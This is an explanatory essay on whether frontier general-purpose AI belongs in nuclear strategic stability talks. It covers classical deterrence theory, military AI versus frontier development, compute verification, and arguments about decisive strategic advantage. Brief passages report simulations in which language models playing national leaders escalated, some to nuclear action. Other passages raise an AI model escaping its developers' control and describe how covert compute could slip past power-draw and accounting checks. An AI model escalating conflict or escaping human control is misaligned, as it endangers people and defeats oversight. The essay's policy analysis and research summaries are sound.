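# Whether Frontier General-Purpose AI Belongs on Strategic Stability Agendas

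## What strategic stability means and what the question asks

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have no strong incentive to strike first, escalate in a crisis or build up arms. American analysts worked out the idea in the 1950s, when they feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy the US bomber force on the ground. Washington and Moscow later made it a stated aim of their arms control agreements. Official discussions of strategic stability are mostly about missiles, warheads, submarines and missile defences.

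Some writers now argue that artificial intelligence belongs on that list. They worry about the development of the most capable general-purpose models, as well as AI inside weapons, and about one state pulling far enough ahead in building these models to dominate all others. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to such systems would itself threaten strategic stability, because a nuclear-armed rival might go to war to stop it. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of AI and a settled meaning for "strategic stability", which governments use in several senses.

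### Why surviving weapons matter

Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles with one warhead each, and a surprise attack destroys 90 of them. The remaining ten may give it a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate with unacceptable damage. If eight of the ten work, the attacker loses up to eight cities. Katzke and Futerman assume that the threat of much less damage would be enough to deter. They write that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk one major city to do so. The US Navy reasoned similarly in the late 1950s when it argued for "finite deterrence", a small force of missile submarines that could survive an attack, in place of a much larger force that could not.

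A missile defence that can stop eight missiles would give the attacker little protection against the full force of 100, since 80 would work and 72 warheads would still arrive. But it would stop all eight working missiles that survive the attacker's strike. Nuclear planners worry about defences that look modest because a defence that is nearly useless against a first strike can be decisive against retaliation.

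The attacker also faces uncertainty. If each missile has a 90% chance of being destroyed, and the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 100 is about 1 in 38,000. At 99% per missile, it is still only about 37%. But these figures depend heavily on independence, and the missiles all rely on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. An attack on NC3 could prevent every surviving missile from being launched.

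Counting weapons reveals little about safety. The United States had 428 atomic weapons in 1951 and the Soviet Union had 25, according to Michael Gerson's chapter in *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013). By 1953 the totals were 1,169 and 120. American officials still feared a surprise attack throughout those years because their bombers might not survive one.

### First-strike, crisis and arms-race stability

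First-strike stability exists when neither side could gain by attacking first, because the other could still retaliate. It depends largely on hardware, such as how well silos can withstand an attack and how accurate missiles are. During the Cold War, analysts built mathematical models of nuclear exchanges to measure it.

Crisis stability means that a crisis does not itself create pressure to attack first. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to develop the theory, described how this pressure can reinforce itself, because each side may consider attacking only out of fear that the other will. Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation compared two vulnerable nuclear powers to gunfighters who die if they draw second.

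James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, points out in his chapter of Colby and Gerson that sound hardware is necessary for crisis stability but does not guarantee it. Emotion, bad advice and misread signals also push leaders towards war. Mobile missiles, for example, strengthen a second-strike capability because they are hard to find. But a government that sends them out of their bases during a crisis may appear to be preparing an attack, and dispersing them also raises the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch.

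Arms-race stability exists when neither side has a strong incentive to build new capabilities in response to the other. Arms races develop over years, whereas crises last hours or days. Acton's main example of instability is the Soviet build-up of long-range missiles from 1962, which he attributes partly to Moscow's fear that its small force could not survive an American attack.

Missile defence can improve first-strike stability while worsening arms-race stability. If the country with 100 missiles puts interceptors around its silos, so that 40 survive an attack instead of ten, its leaders have less reason to fire early in a crisis and the rival has less reason to try a first strike. But the rival's planners cannot be sure that the interceptors, or the next generation of them, will not protect cities as well, so they order more missiles to be safe. A defence built around cities from the start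 worsens both kinds of stability, because it weakens the other side's retaliation and gives that side a reason to build more missiles.

Robert McNamara, US defence secretary in the 1960s, persuaded Soviet leaders that missile defences complemented pre-emptive attack, and in 1972 the two countries restricted such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Washington and Moscow still called the treaty fundamentally important to strategic stability in the *US-Russia Statement on Nuclear Disarmament Issues* (1999), printed in Disarmament Diplomacy. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

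A state that attacks first may be acting pre-emptively or preventively, and the difference matters a good deal for AI. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack believed to be imminent. According to Acton, Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied entirely on pre-empting an American strike. A preventive attack aims to stop a future shift in power, even if the attacker does not expect to be attacked soon. In 1954 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff presented President Eisenhower with a study that recommended considering a deliberately provoked war with the Soviet Union "in the near future". Eisenhower rejected it and approved a policy that ruled out preventive war.

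Schelling's theory of crises deals with pre-emption, but the fear about AI is mostly that a state will attack preventively, bombing or sabotaging a rival's data centres before the rival has built anything decisive. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack "preemptive", but on the usual distinction it is preventive, and the classical remedies for crisis instability may not work against it. Survivable missiles reassure a leader who fears an imminent attack. They reassure a leader worried about the balance of power in five years only if he expects the missiles to still deter by then.

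### From Schelling and Halperin to the 1990 joint statement

In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, a short book from a summer study organized by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It opens by observing that the most mischievous thing about modern strategic weapons is the enormous advantage they may give to whichever side starts a war. Schelling and Halperin therefore argued that arms control, which earlier advocates had largely equated with disarmament, should aim to make war less likely by restricting the forces that tempt either side to shoot first and by leaving both with a secure means of retaliation.

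The conclusions were odd. Schelling called weapons that could only hurt people "good", since nobody gains by firing them first, and weapons accurate enough to destroy an opponent's missiles "bad". McNamara told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviet Union was building invulnerable forces. When some senators asked why he did not want the enemy to be vulnerable, he replied that Soviet leaders would consider attacking only if they thought they were vulnerable to an American first strike.

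All this assumed that Soviet leaders reasoned as American analysts did. Gerson notes that the analysts had almost no evidence for this. Soviet doctrine later gave reason to doubt it, since Moscow planned for how to fight a nuclear war and kept building weapons after it had a secure second-strike capability. Acton responds that reducing a rival's fear of being struck first is especially important when that rival is prepared to fight. This is a good argument, and it means stability can be worth pursuing even with a government that rejects the theory.

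Diplomats adopted the vocabulary all the same. The fullest short statement of it dates from 1 June 1990, when Washington and Moscow set out their aims for the negotiations that would follow the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). In the text held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990), they undertook to seek agreements that would improve the survivability of forces, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike and put offensive and defensive weapons in an appropriate relationship. They also agreed to reduce the number of warheads on each missile, because concentrated warheads are easier to destroy in a first strike. An attacker who assigns two warheads to each silo needs 200 to destroy 100 single-warhead missiles. If the same 100 warheads sit on ten missiles, the attacker needs only 20, and each one used destroys five.

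Two less famous provisions bear on AI. The sides promised to tell each other every January what changes they planned in their arsenals that year. They also promised further measures to reduce the chance that accident, miscalculation, terrorism or "unexpected technological breakthrough" would lead to nuclear war. So in 1990 the governments that did most to define strategic stability accepted that a new technology could upset it, though nothing in the text suggests they had computing in mind.

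Katzke and Futerman build on this document but overstate its standing when they call it the only formal agreement on strategic stability to date. The US-Soviet *Joint Statement of Principles and Basic Guidelines for Subsequent Negotiations* of June 1979, archived by CVCE, already contains the phrase. In 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin issued a *Joint Statement on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Security*, printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents. The 1990 text still matters because of what the parties put into it.

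### Narrow and broad meanings

Acton reports that Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the New START treaty negotiations, distinguished three uses of "strategic stability". The narrowest means that nuclear rivals have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more. A wider use means the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. The widest describes a region or a world whose states live in harmony.

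Acton's definition is narrower still. He counts a relationship as unstable only when a state changes its forces, or fires them, out of concern that its adversary might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. He excludes cases where a weak state threatens nuclear use because it is losing a conventional war. He argues that the two problems have different remedies, with hardened command systems helping in the first case and conventional arms control in the second. If AI gave one side overwhelming superiority on the battlefield and the other turned to its nuclear weapons, that would count as instability in Warner's narrow sense but not in Acton's.

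Russia has long preferred a broader definition. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said in 2011 that Russia would accept no further nuclear cuts until the parties had addressed every factor affecting strategic stability, including imbalances in conventional forces. Acton compares the Russian usage to "diplomatic spackling paste". China Daily (2016) reported that in June 2016 Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping jointly called the nuclear-centred concept outdated and asked other countries to take a wider view of stability. According to SHINE's *China, Russia agree strategic stability vow*, they also objected to states and alliances that seek decisive advantage in military "and relevant technology".

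The two governments went further in the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They objected to military alliances close to other nuclear powers' borders, intermediate-range missiles, the American "Golden Dome" missile defence plan, weapons in space, and the AUKUS partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Parts of the statement are entirely classical, such as the accusation that some nuclear states plan to launch a disarming first strike and then use missile defences to intercept the weakened retaliation, as in the case of the ten surviving missiles. The rest, including a demand for "equal and indivisible security", concerns the general conduct of the United States and its allies.

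Chinese specialists have a further difficulty with the term, because much of their literature treats balance and symmetry as part of strategic stability. Some have concluded that the classical theory cannot apply directly to two countries as unequal as China and the United States. The notion of "asymmetric strategic stability", which Katzke and Futerman attribute to Chinese strategists, avoids this problem because it requires only that each side remain vulnerable to the other. If one country has 1,000 missiles and the other has 100, of which ten would survive an attack and reach their targets, the relationship is unequal but may still be stable. This is consistent with Schelling's account, in which equality does not guarantee stability because two equal forces are unstable if each can destroy the other.

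The phrase gained another use in 2026. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi promoted a vision that Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) renders as "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Junmin Wang, a sociologist who contributed to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, describes it as a new concept for the relationship and an update of the "strategic stability" language that the US government had adopted that February. The issues surrounding it included AI chips, rare earths, new boards for trade and investment, and a dialogue on AI. Because the phrase here describes how the two powers intend to get along in general, with nuclear forces only one part of that, agreement on it does not show that AI has joined a nuclear agenda.

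The narrow sense is more useful for judging AI. If any bid for technological superiority disturbs strategic stability, then an AI race does so by definition, and concluding that it does adds nothing. Using the narrow sense requires showing how a model in a data centre would change a nuclear power's reasons to strike, escalate or arm. Dale Walton and Colin Gray, also writing in Colby and Gerson, object that a focus on arsenals is archaic in a world of many powers, where economics and politics decide whether war comes. They are probably right about the causes of war, but Acton replies that the narrow concept is meant to explain only one way an existing conflict might turn nuclear.

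### What happens in strategic stability talks

Strategic stability talks are official dialogues between nuclear-armed states on the risks of nuclear war and arms control. Diplomats usually lead them, and defence officials, military officers and weapons specialists also take part. The most ambitious outcome is a treaty with numerical limits and inspections. Talks can also lead to notifications, data exchanges or statements of principle. In January 2022, for example, the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

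Talks can also yield nothing. Western and Eastern experts met in Geneva in November 1958 to study how to prevent surprise attack. The American side wanted a technical discussion of inspection, while the Soviet side wanted to discuss the sources of the danger and proposed cutting foreign troops in Europe by a third and banning nuclear weapons from Germany. The experts left after five weeks without agreeing on what the subject was. Even successful talks have had limited effects. Acton credits the ABM Treaty and START with a positive but modest contribution, and thinks survivable forces, which each country first decided to build on its own, did more.

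The nuclear channels were in poor condition at the start of 2026. The United States and Russia opened a Strategic Stability Dialogue in 2021, with one working group on future arms control and another on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", a title broad enough to cover technologies other than nuclear weapons. Washington suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A year later Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear forces, and the treaty expired in February 2026. American and Chinese officials held a round of arms control consultations in November 2023, but Beijing halted them in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan. The US-China dialogue on AI involves different people. Fudan University names the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as the American representative.

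### Frontier AI, AGI and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same general-purpose model can write code, summarize intelligence reports and answer questions in biology, unlike software built for one job, such as guiding a missile or sorting radar images. Because models keep improving, an agreement that defined frontier models by a fixed level of capability would soon cover ordinary products.

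Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. People disagree about which tasks count and how to test them, so two governments could sign a text about AGI and disagree about whether AGI already exists. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is different from "super intelligence", or SI, which the US government adopted in 2026 as a name for AI in general.

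The argument depends on which of these terms is used. Katzke and Futerman write about superintelligence because it offers the clearest case for a decisive military advantage. They suggest that the gains from AGI might come from spreading it through an economy, and that a country that was not first to build it could still benefit. A claim about superintelligence therefore may not hold for AGI, let alone for the models on sale today.

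### Three questions

Whether frontier AI affects strategic stability is a question about causes. The answer could be yes for one effect, such as its effect on the security of NC3, and no for another.

Even if frontier AI affects strategic stability, that alone does not mean rival powers should discuss it. Missile submarines changed the nuclear balance more than most treaties did, and neither superpower needed the other's consent to build them. Talks make sense when one side's safety depends on what the other does or believes, and when talking would not give away more than it gains. Rivals may also have reason to discuss dangers that don't affect the nuclear balance, as they do with chemical terrorism.

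Whether strategic stability talks are the right place to discuss AI depends on who takes part, what they know, and whether a new item would help the existing agenda or cause it to fail, as the dispute over scope did in 1958. A government can believe that AI matters to stability and want to talk about it, but still prefer another forum. China and Russia came close to that position in 2025. In a statement devoted solely to strategic stability, they called for more cooperation on military AI bilaterally and in specialized forums, above all the expert group on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

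## Military uses of AI and the development of frontier AI as separate agenda items

Some proposals to put AI on the agenda of strategic stability talks concern what armed forces do with it, in early warning, targeting, advice to commanders and autonomous weapons. Others concern the development of general-purpose AI, which happens in data centres, through training runs and the use of AI to speed up AI research. The subjects overlap because the same model can have both military and civilian uses. But limits on military use and limits on development would apply to different people and require inspectors to look for different things.

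### What each item would contain

Talks about military uses of AI would deal with particular functions. Officials might ask whether software may send a warning of attack straight to national leaders, how long an operator has to overrule it, or whether a weapon may choose its own targets. Military AI is already linked to nuclear forces. The Pentagon's plan to connect its forces' data networks relies on AI to sort information for commanders, and one of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

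They also cite simulations by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five language models played national decision-makers. All five escalated, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Those models are long out of date, and a simulation is a poor guide to how a real staff would use a current model. Still, a government could reasonably want to know whether its rival's commanders would take advice from a language model in a crisis.

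A limit on military uses of AI would apply to particular functions. A state might promise never to let AI authorize a nuclear launch, as some already have in some form, or to keep autonomous weapons out of a certain area. The defence ministry commands the people and owns the equipment, so it could comply by giving orders, without anyone having to build models differently.

Talks about frontier development would cover the size of training runs, tests before release, the construction of data centres and the supervision of AI systems that do research. The talks could start with a modest step, such as the prior notice of major model releases and significant capability upgrades that Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suggests in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

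A binding limit requires a measurable quantity, usually compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a compute threshold above which a violation becomes possible. Negotiators could set it as a total number of operations or as a number of operations per second, and they would also have to specify which chips to track. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second reaches a total of 10^26 in about 12 days, while a cluster a tenth of the size takes just under four months. A cap on speed alone would therefore not stop a developer who was willing to run a smaller cluster for longer. A cap on total operations would address this, but inspectors could not verify it just by looking at the building.

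Private companies do most frontier AI development, so a government could comply with an agreement on it only by making those companies follow it, through laws, licences or control over the supply of chips. The government would also need to know about computing abroad because, as Brundage points out, one country may operate a data centre in another.

### Three hard cases

Fujimoto and Benz define military AI systems as those that military institutions develop, operate or use. By that definition, a commercial model becomes a military system once a military headquarters uses it to summarize intelligence and draft plans. Militaries were already close to doing this in 2024, when *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) listed two commercial products, Donovan and AIP, that were being tested for battlefield assessment and planning.

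Treating a general-purpose model as a military system because an army uses it is sensible for rules about use, such as requiring an officer to check every target the model suggests, but it works badly for rules about the model itself. If a treaty capped the compute used to train military systems, and a company had exceeded the cap in training a model for the general public, either the army would have to stop using the model or the company would have to train smaller models for everyone. The army's use of the model belongs under military uses, and the training run belongs under frontier development, whoever the customers are.

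A civilian data centre that could switch to weapons research is harder to assign to one agenda item. Hickey notes that computing power set aside for climate modelling can equally run simulations for military planning. The building and chips stay the same, and even Brundage, who is fairly hopeful about verification, doubts that outward signs alone will show whether the work is civilian or military. Inspectors enforcing a ban on weapons research would therefore have to examine the work itself. They would not need to know a model's purpose to enforce a cap on the compute used for it, since the cap would apply to a drug company and a weapons laboratory alike. But a weapons project might need far less compute than the cap allows. The centre's total capacity is therefore a matter for talks on frontier development, while a ban on particular weapons research needs its own rules.

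The last case is an AI system that designs better AI and has no military user. A company might run thousands of copies of a model that write code, plan experiments and improve the model's successor. Fujimoto and Benz's definition of military AI excludes this work, and a defence ministry would have no commitments to make about it. A rival might still worry about it more than about any single weapon, because the successor could improve the owner's weapons, intelligence and industry at once.

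Compute thresholds are hard to apply to automated research, because a limit on training runs would not cover copies of a trained model doing the research. Brundage also observes that better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a system that discovers them would weaken a fixed cap without breaching it. An agreement meant to cover automated research would have to count large-scale running of models as well as training, and would probably need terms on human supervision.

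### The arms control "dead zone"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to the same volume as Brundage, think efforts to control AI itself will fail. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, based on two properties of a technology. One is distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. The other is integration, meaning how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy.

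Military and civilian uses of AI are hard to tell apart. Software that plans deliveries for a supermarket can also plan deliveries of ammunition, and a state that wants to cheat can present the military version as the civilian one. An inspector who sees only the building and the chips cannot tell the difference, so verification requires access to algorithms, training data and records of use. But because the same technology is also used in many other military systems and commercial products, that access would show inspectors far more than the treaty covers, including weaknesses to exploit in a war and trade secrets to pass to companies in their own country. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that governments will refuse the inspections and go on competing, even where both sides would gain from restraint.

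Nuclear inspectors, like AI inspectors, need close access, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Shipping is everywhere, but warships are easy to recognize without close access. AI is widely used, and its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, so Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

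Space technology is a closer parallel to AI. During talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the US Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove the Shuttle harmless, and the talks produced no agreement.

The argument is strongest against rules that permit civilian AI and forbid military AI, because those rules require inspectors to tell the two apart. It is therefore at least as serious an obstacle to a verified limit on military uses as to a limit on frontier development. Inspectors checking a cap on all very large training runs would only have to distinguish large runs from small ones. They might still see valuable secrets, and the cap would also restrain civilian industry, which is a serious drawback.

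Vaynman and Volpe also overstate their case when they write that the drawbacks of transparency "inevitably" outweigh the benefits. The drawbacks depend on how much an inspector has to see, and the benefits depend on how frightened governments are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a severe enough threat can get rivals to cooperate fairly quickly.

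The chapter also rests on some optimistic assumptions. It predicts that the major powers will reach important milestones without a substantial gap between them, and that breakthroughs will be fairly visible because companies lead the work. Its proposed remedy, a "cartel" of leading states and firms that would make military AI recognizable, depends on these assumptions. The chapter acknowledges that if the first state to build AGI gained a massive advantage, the temptation to cheat could be too great for any agreement. The proposal is therefore meant for a world where the first state gains no such advantage, though the possibility that it would is the most alarming argument for discussing frontier development.

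### Counting compute

Brundage offers a partial reply. A chip can perform only so many operations per second, and a few companies supply most of the advanced chips and the machines that make them. If inspectors know where the chips are and how their owners used most of them, the capacity left unaccounted for, which Brundage calls "dark compute", sets a limit on what anyone could have done in secret. This method is known as compute accounting.

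Suppose a data centre can perform 100 units of computing in a year and a forbidden training run needs 30. If the operator can account for 85 units, the other 15 are too few for a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that operators do this by letting inspectors re-run part of the work and classify the rest. It also notes that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so an operator might declare a run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. In the example, an honest operator who declared 60 units would have used 90. Inspectors would find 40 units unaccounted for, enough for a forbidden run, though only 10 were unused.

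Computing uses power, so electricity meters offer a partial check on hidden computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much could go undetected in a power record. Based on measurements of Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. A cheat who matched the expected energy use could hide at least 0.41 of that capacity, which in the example is 41 units and more than enough. The figure fell to 0.059, or about six units, under the tightest restrictions, which include letting the verifier re-run the declared work under observed conditions. However, these restrictions require some of the access that Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse.

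Engineers are trying to make such access less revealing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes protected areas inside chips that could certify that a training run stayed below a threshold without disclosing the model or its data. It judges that the method still needs research before regulators could rely on it for AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world, which would provide raw evidence of how the operator used the chips. It does not address undeclared data centres.

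Baker and colleagues treat detecting hidden data centres as a separate task. They propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think states could eventually be confident of catching violations that use thousands of chips for several months. But they expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The methods that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

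Compute accounting is a good answer to the claim that verification must expose everything, but governments could not yet rely on it for their security.

### What talks on military uses alone would miss and gain

Fujimoto and Benz show how hard it is to discuss military AI without also discussing frontier AI development. They worry that researchers' attention to superintelligence may distract from more immediate dangers, and they propose exploring compute limits for military systems only, to spare civilian innovation. This would make sense if compute were a better indicator of danger in military systems than in general-purpose ones. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

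Yet their "prominent example" of military AI arms control is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Such a bid could take place entirely in commercial data centres with no military users, so MAIM may not concern military AI by their own definition.

Talks confined to military uses of AI would not cover the development of frontier systems. A government could keep every promise about autonomous weapons and human control while a company on its territory trained the system a rival government feared. The talks would also barely address automated AI research, or a model that escaped its developers' control before any military had adopted it.

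A separate agenda item on military uses of AI would let officials discuss something they have authority over, and it would connect directly with dangers they already know. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Two nuclear powers don't need to agree on what AGI is before they discuss whether an officer in his position could still overrule the computer.

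Talks on military uses would be easier to hold than talks on frontier development, but the results would not be easier to verify. Fujimoto and Benz note that inspectors under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No instrument can show whether a commander's software is advising him or deciding for him. Some promises about military use are still worth having without inspection. Fujimoto and Benz argue that each side may be safer if its adversary keeps people in charge of its weapons, and a government that distrusts its own software has reason to keep people in charge anyway. But a state that promises to stop a profitable training run gives up something it wants, so it will ask for proof that its rival has done the same.

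## Whether AGI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage

A government has far more to fear from a rival's training run if the resulting system could let the rival dominate everyone else. The usual term for such a lead, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition of it as a lead, in technology and in other respects, that is large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination".

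A large military lead is not enough to give a state a decisive strategic advantage. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea and about 14 times its population, but it cannot safely invade it. The political scientist James Fearon uses this example in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues to show how nuclear weapons changed the balance of power. Before 1945, a country as small and poor as North Korea would have been helpless against a determined major power unless another major power was its ally.

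Economic dominance falls short of a decisive advantage for the same reason. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI chips to become a basis of national power because AI agents running on them could do the work of skilled employees. A country with far more chips might outproduce everyone else. But wealth used to bring security mainly by paying for larger armed forces, and a rival no longer has to match those forces if it has even a modest nuclear force that can survive an attack.

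Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who also proposed MAIM, distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's critical infrastructure or a much better generation of drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also have overturned the nuclear balance, leaving its rivals at its mercy. Only a strategic monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power.

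The harm a state would suffer in using its advantage also matters. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a state almost certain to achieve its aims against any adversary, from an "overwhelming" one, which lets it do so with almost no losses of its own. A state that could defeat China but would lose two cities doing so has only a decisive advantage. If Katzke and Futerman are right that Washington would not trade one major city for victory, nuclear deterrence would still work against that state, so the
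concern for strategic stability is an overwhelming advantage.

Fearon starts from a list of five "hard national security problems" by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, which includes these fears. AGI might suddenly give "wonder weapons" to whoever gets it first, shift the global balance of power, help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction, lead to artificial entities that themselves threaten security, or increase strategic instability. A decisive strategic advantage could come from either of the first two, but Fearon considers neither likely enough to justify intensive racing or attacks on a rival's programme. He worries more about amateurs, because he thinks more than one of the world's eight billion people would release a deadly pathogen if AGI showed them how. He also worries more about small groups running propaganda campaigns that destroy social trust. He gives strategic instability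 some weight and takes no position on artificial entities.

### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting a decisive strategic advantage usually runs as follows:

1. AI speeds up its own development.
2. The leader's gap over its rivals therefore widens.
3. The leader turns the gap into new weapons or defences.
4. These weapons or defences defeat nuclear retaliation.
5. Rivals cannot catch up or steal the technology in time.

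Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, if the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 17%. No government would ignore a 17% chance of losing its independence. The figure covers only this route to a decisive advantage. A single discovery might give one state a large enough lead without any self-improvement, and a leader could dominate countries that have no nuclear weapons or nuclear allies without having to defeat nuclear retaliation.

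### How strong the feedback is

AI already does some of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people at the company copied short snippets of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, after which coding agents began to write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files at a time. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, the result is a feedback loop, and its strength determines whether progress accelerates sharply.

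*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a network of such loops. It shows that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. As a simplified example, suppose a 10% improvement in models makes research 8% more productive, which makes the next models 6% better. The elasticities are 0.8 and 0.75, so their product is 0.6. The next turn of the loop adds 3.6%, the one after that adds about 2.2%, and the total improvement levels off at about 25%. If the product were above one, each turn would add more than the last.

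Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. Two of the nine economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" in a note published with METR (2026), an organization that assesses risks from frontier AI. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up progress in algorithms. A shortage of data, computing power or experiments could end an acceleration early, but they do not find the evidence for such bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

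The economists also consider it possible that AI will improve narrowly, with a company's models getting steadily better at AI research benchmarks but not much better at other valuable work. Getting better at training language models does not by itself make a state better at finding submarines. AI already speeds up its own development in a weak sense, but nobody has shown that it does so in the strong sense the rest of the argument requires.

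### Whether the gap widens

Faster AI progress does not necessarily favour the leader, because research organizations that share improvements could all speed up together. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several such organizations and finds that shared improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organization is self-amplifying on its own.

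The AI race also has no obvious end point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, and there may be no level at which a one-level lead is decisive. People who favour racing seem to assume that such a level exists. Delaney agrees that reaching superintelligence a week before a rival would not bring supremacy, because supremacy depends on the size of the gap.

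Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give some reasons why a large lead may be hard to gain. Adding more computing power and data seems to bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier costs more than catching up with it. A follower can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, which is called distillation. But they accept that AI might keep discovering more efficient algorithms, and that these discoveries might escape the diminishing returns. Delaney, who collects arguments on both sides, adds that a small lead could grow quickly once the leader had automated AI research, and that the leader could then interfere with its rivals' projects.

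A very fast series of such improvements, often called an intelligence explosion, is the most likely way for a large gap to appear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such an explosion would also make people more likely to lose control of the leading systems. If they did, no state would hold the advantage, though rival states would still have reason to worry.

Current lead times are only a partial guide to whether one state could gain a decisive advantage. Comparing the benchmark scores of two countries' models shows how long the follower took to match the leader under current conditions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that talented staff still moved between leading laboratories and countries and that many frontier models were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download them. A short lag is good evidence that a lead is hard to keep while these conditions last, but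 it is little evidence of how long a lead would last if the leader kept its best model secret and used it for research.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If a follower stays six months behind while the leader's progress becomes ten times faster, the gap grows to five years of progress at the old rate. Model quality is also only part of a country's strength. One point Delaney collects is that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. With equal models, a state with ten times as many chips can run roughly ten times as many copies.

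Lead times can be evidence against the claim that one state already has a commanding lead, but they cannot establish whether a state could gain one later.

### From ideas to weapons

Hendrycks and colleagues see superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, and compare its sole owner to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) asks readers to imagine the Allies in the Second World War with tens of millions of Robert Oppenheimers instead of one.

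Military ideas produced by an AGI would still have to be turned into equipment. Fearon gives the example of an AGI that works out how to make drone swarms extremely effective. People would have to build the factories, settle the production process and fit the drones into an army, which involves thousands of decisions. Many of those people would disagree or keep useful information to themselves. He suspects that the country that uses AGI to make its defence industry radically more efficient will gain the most militarily, and that this depends more on government and society than on AGI.

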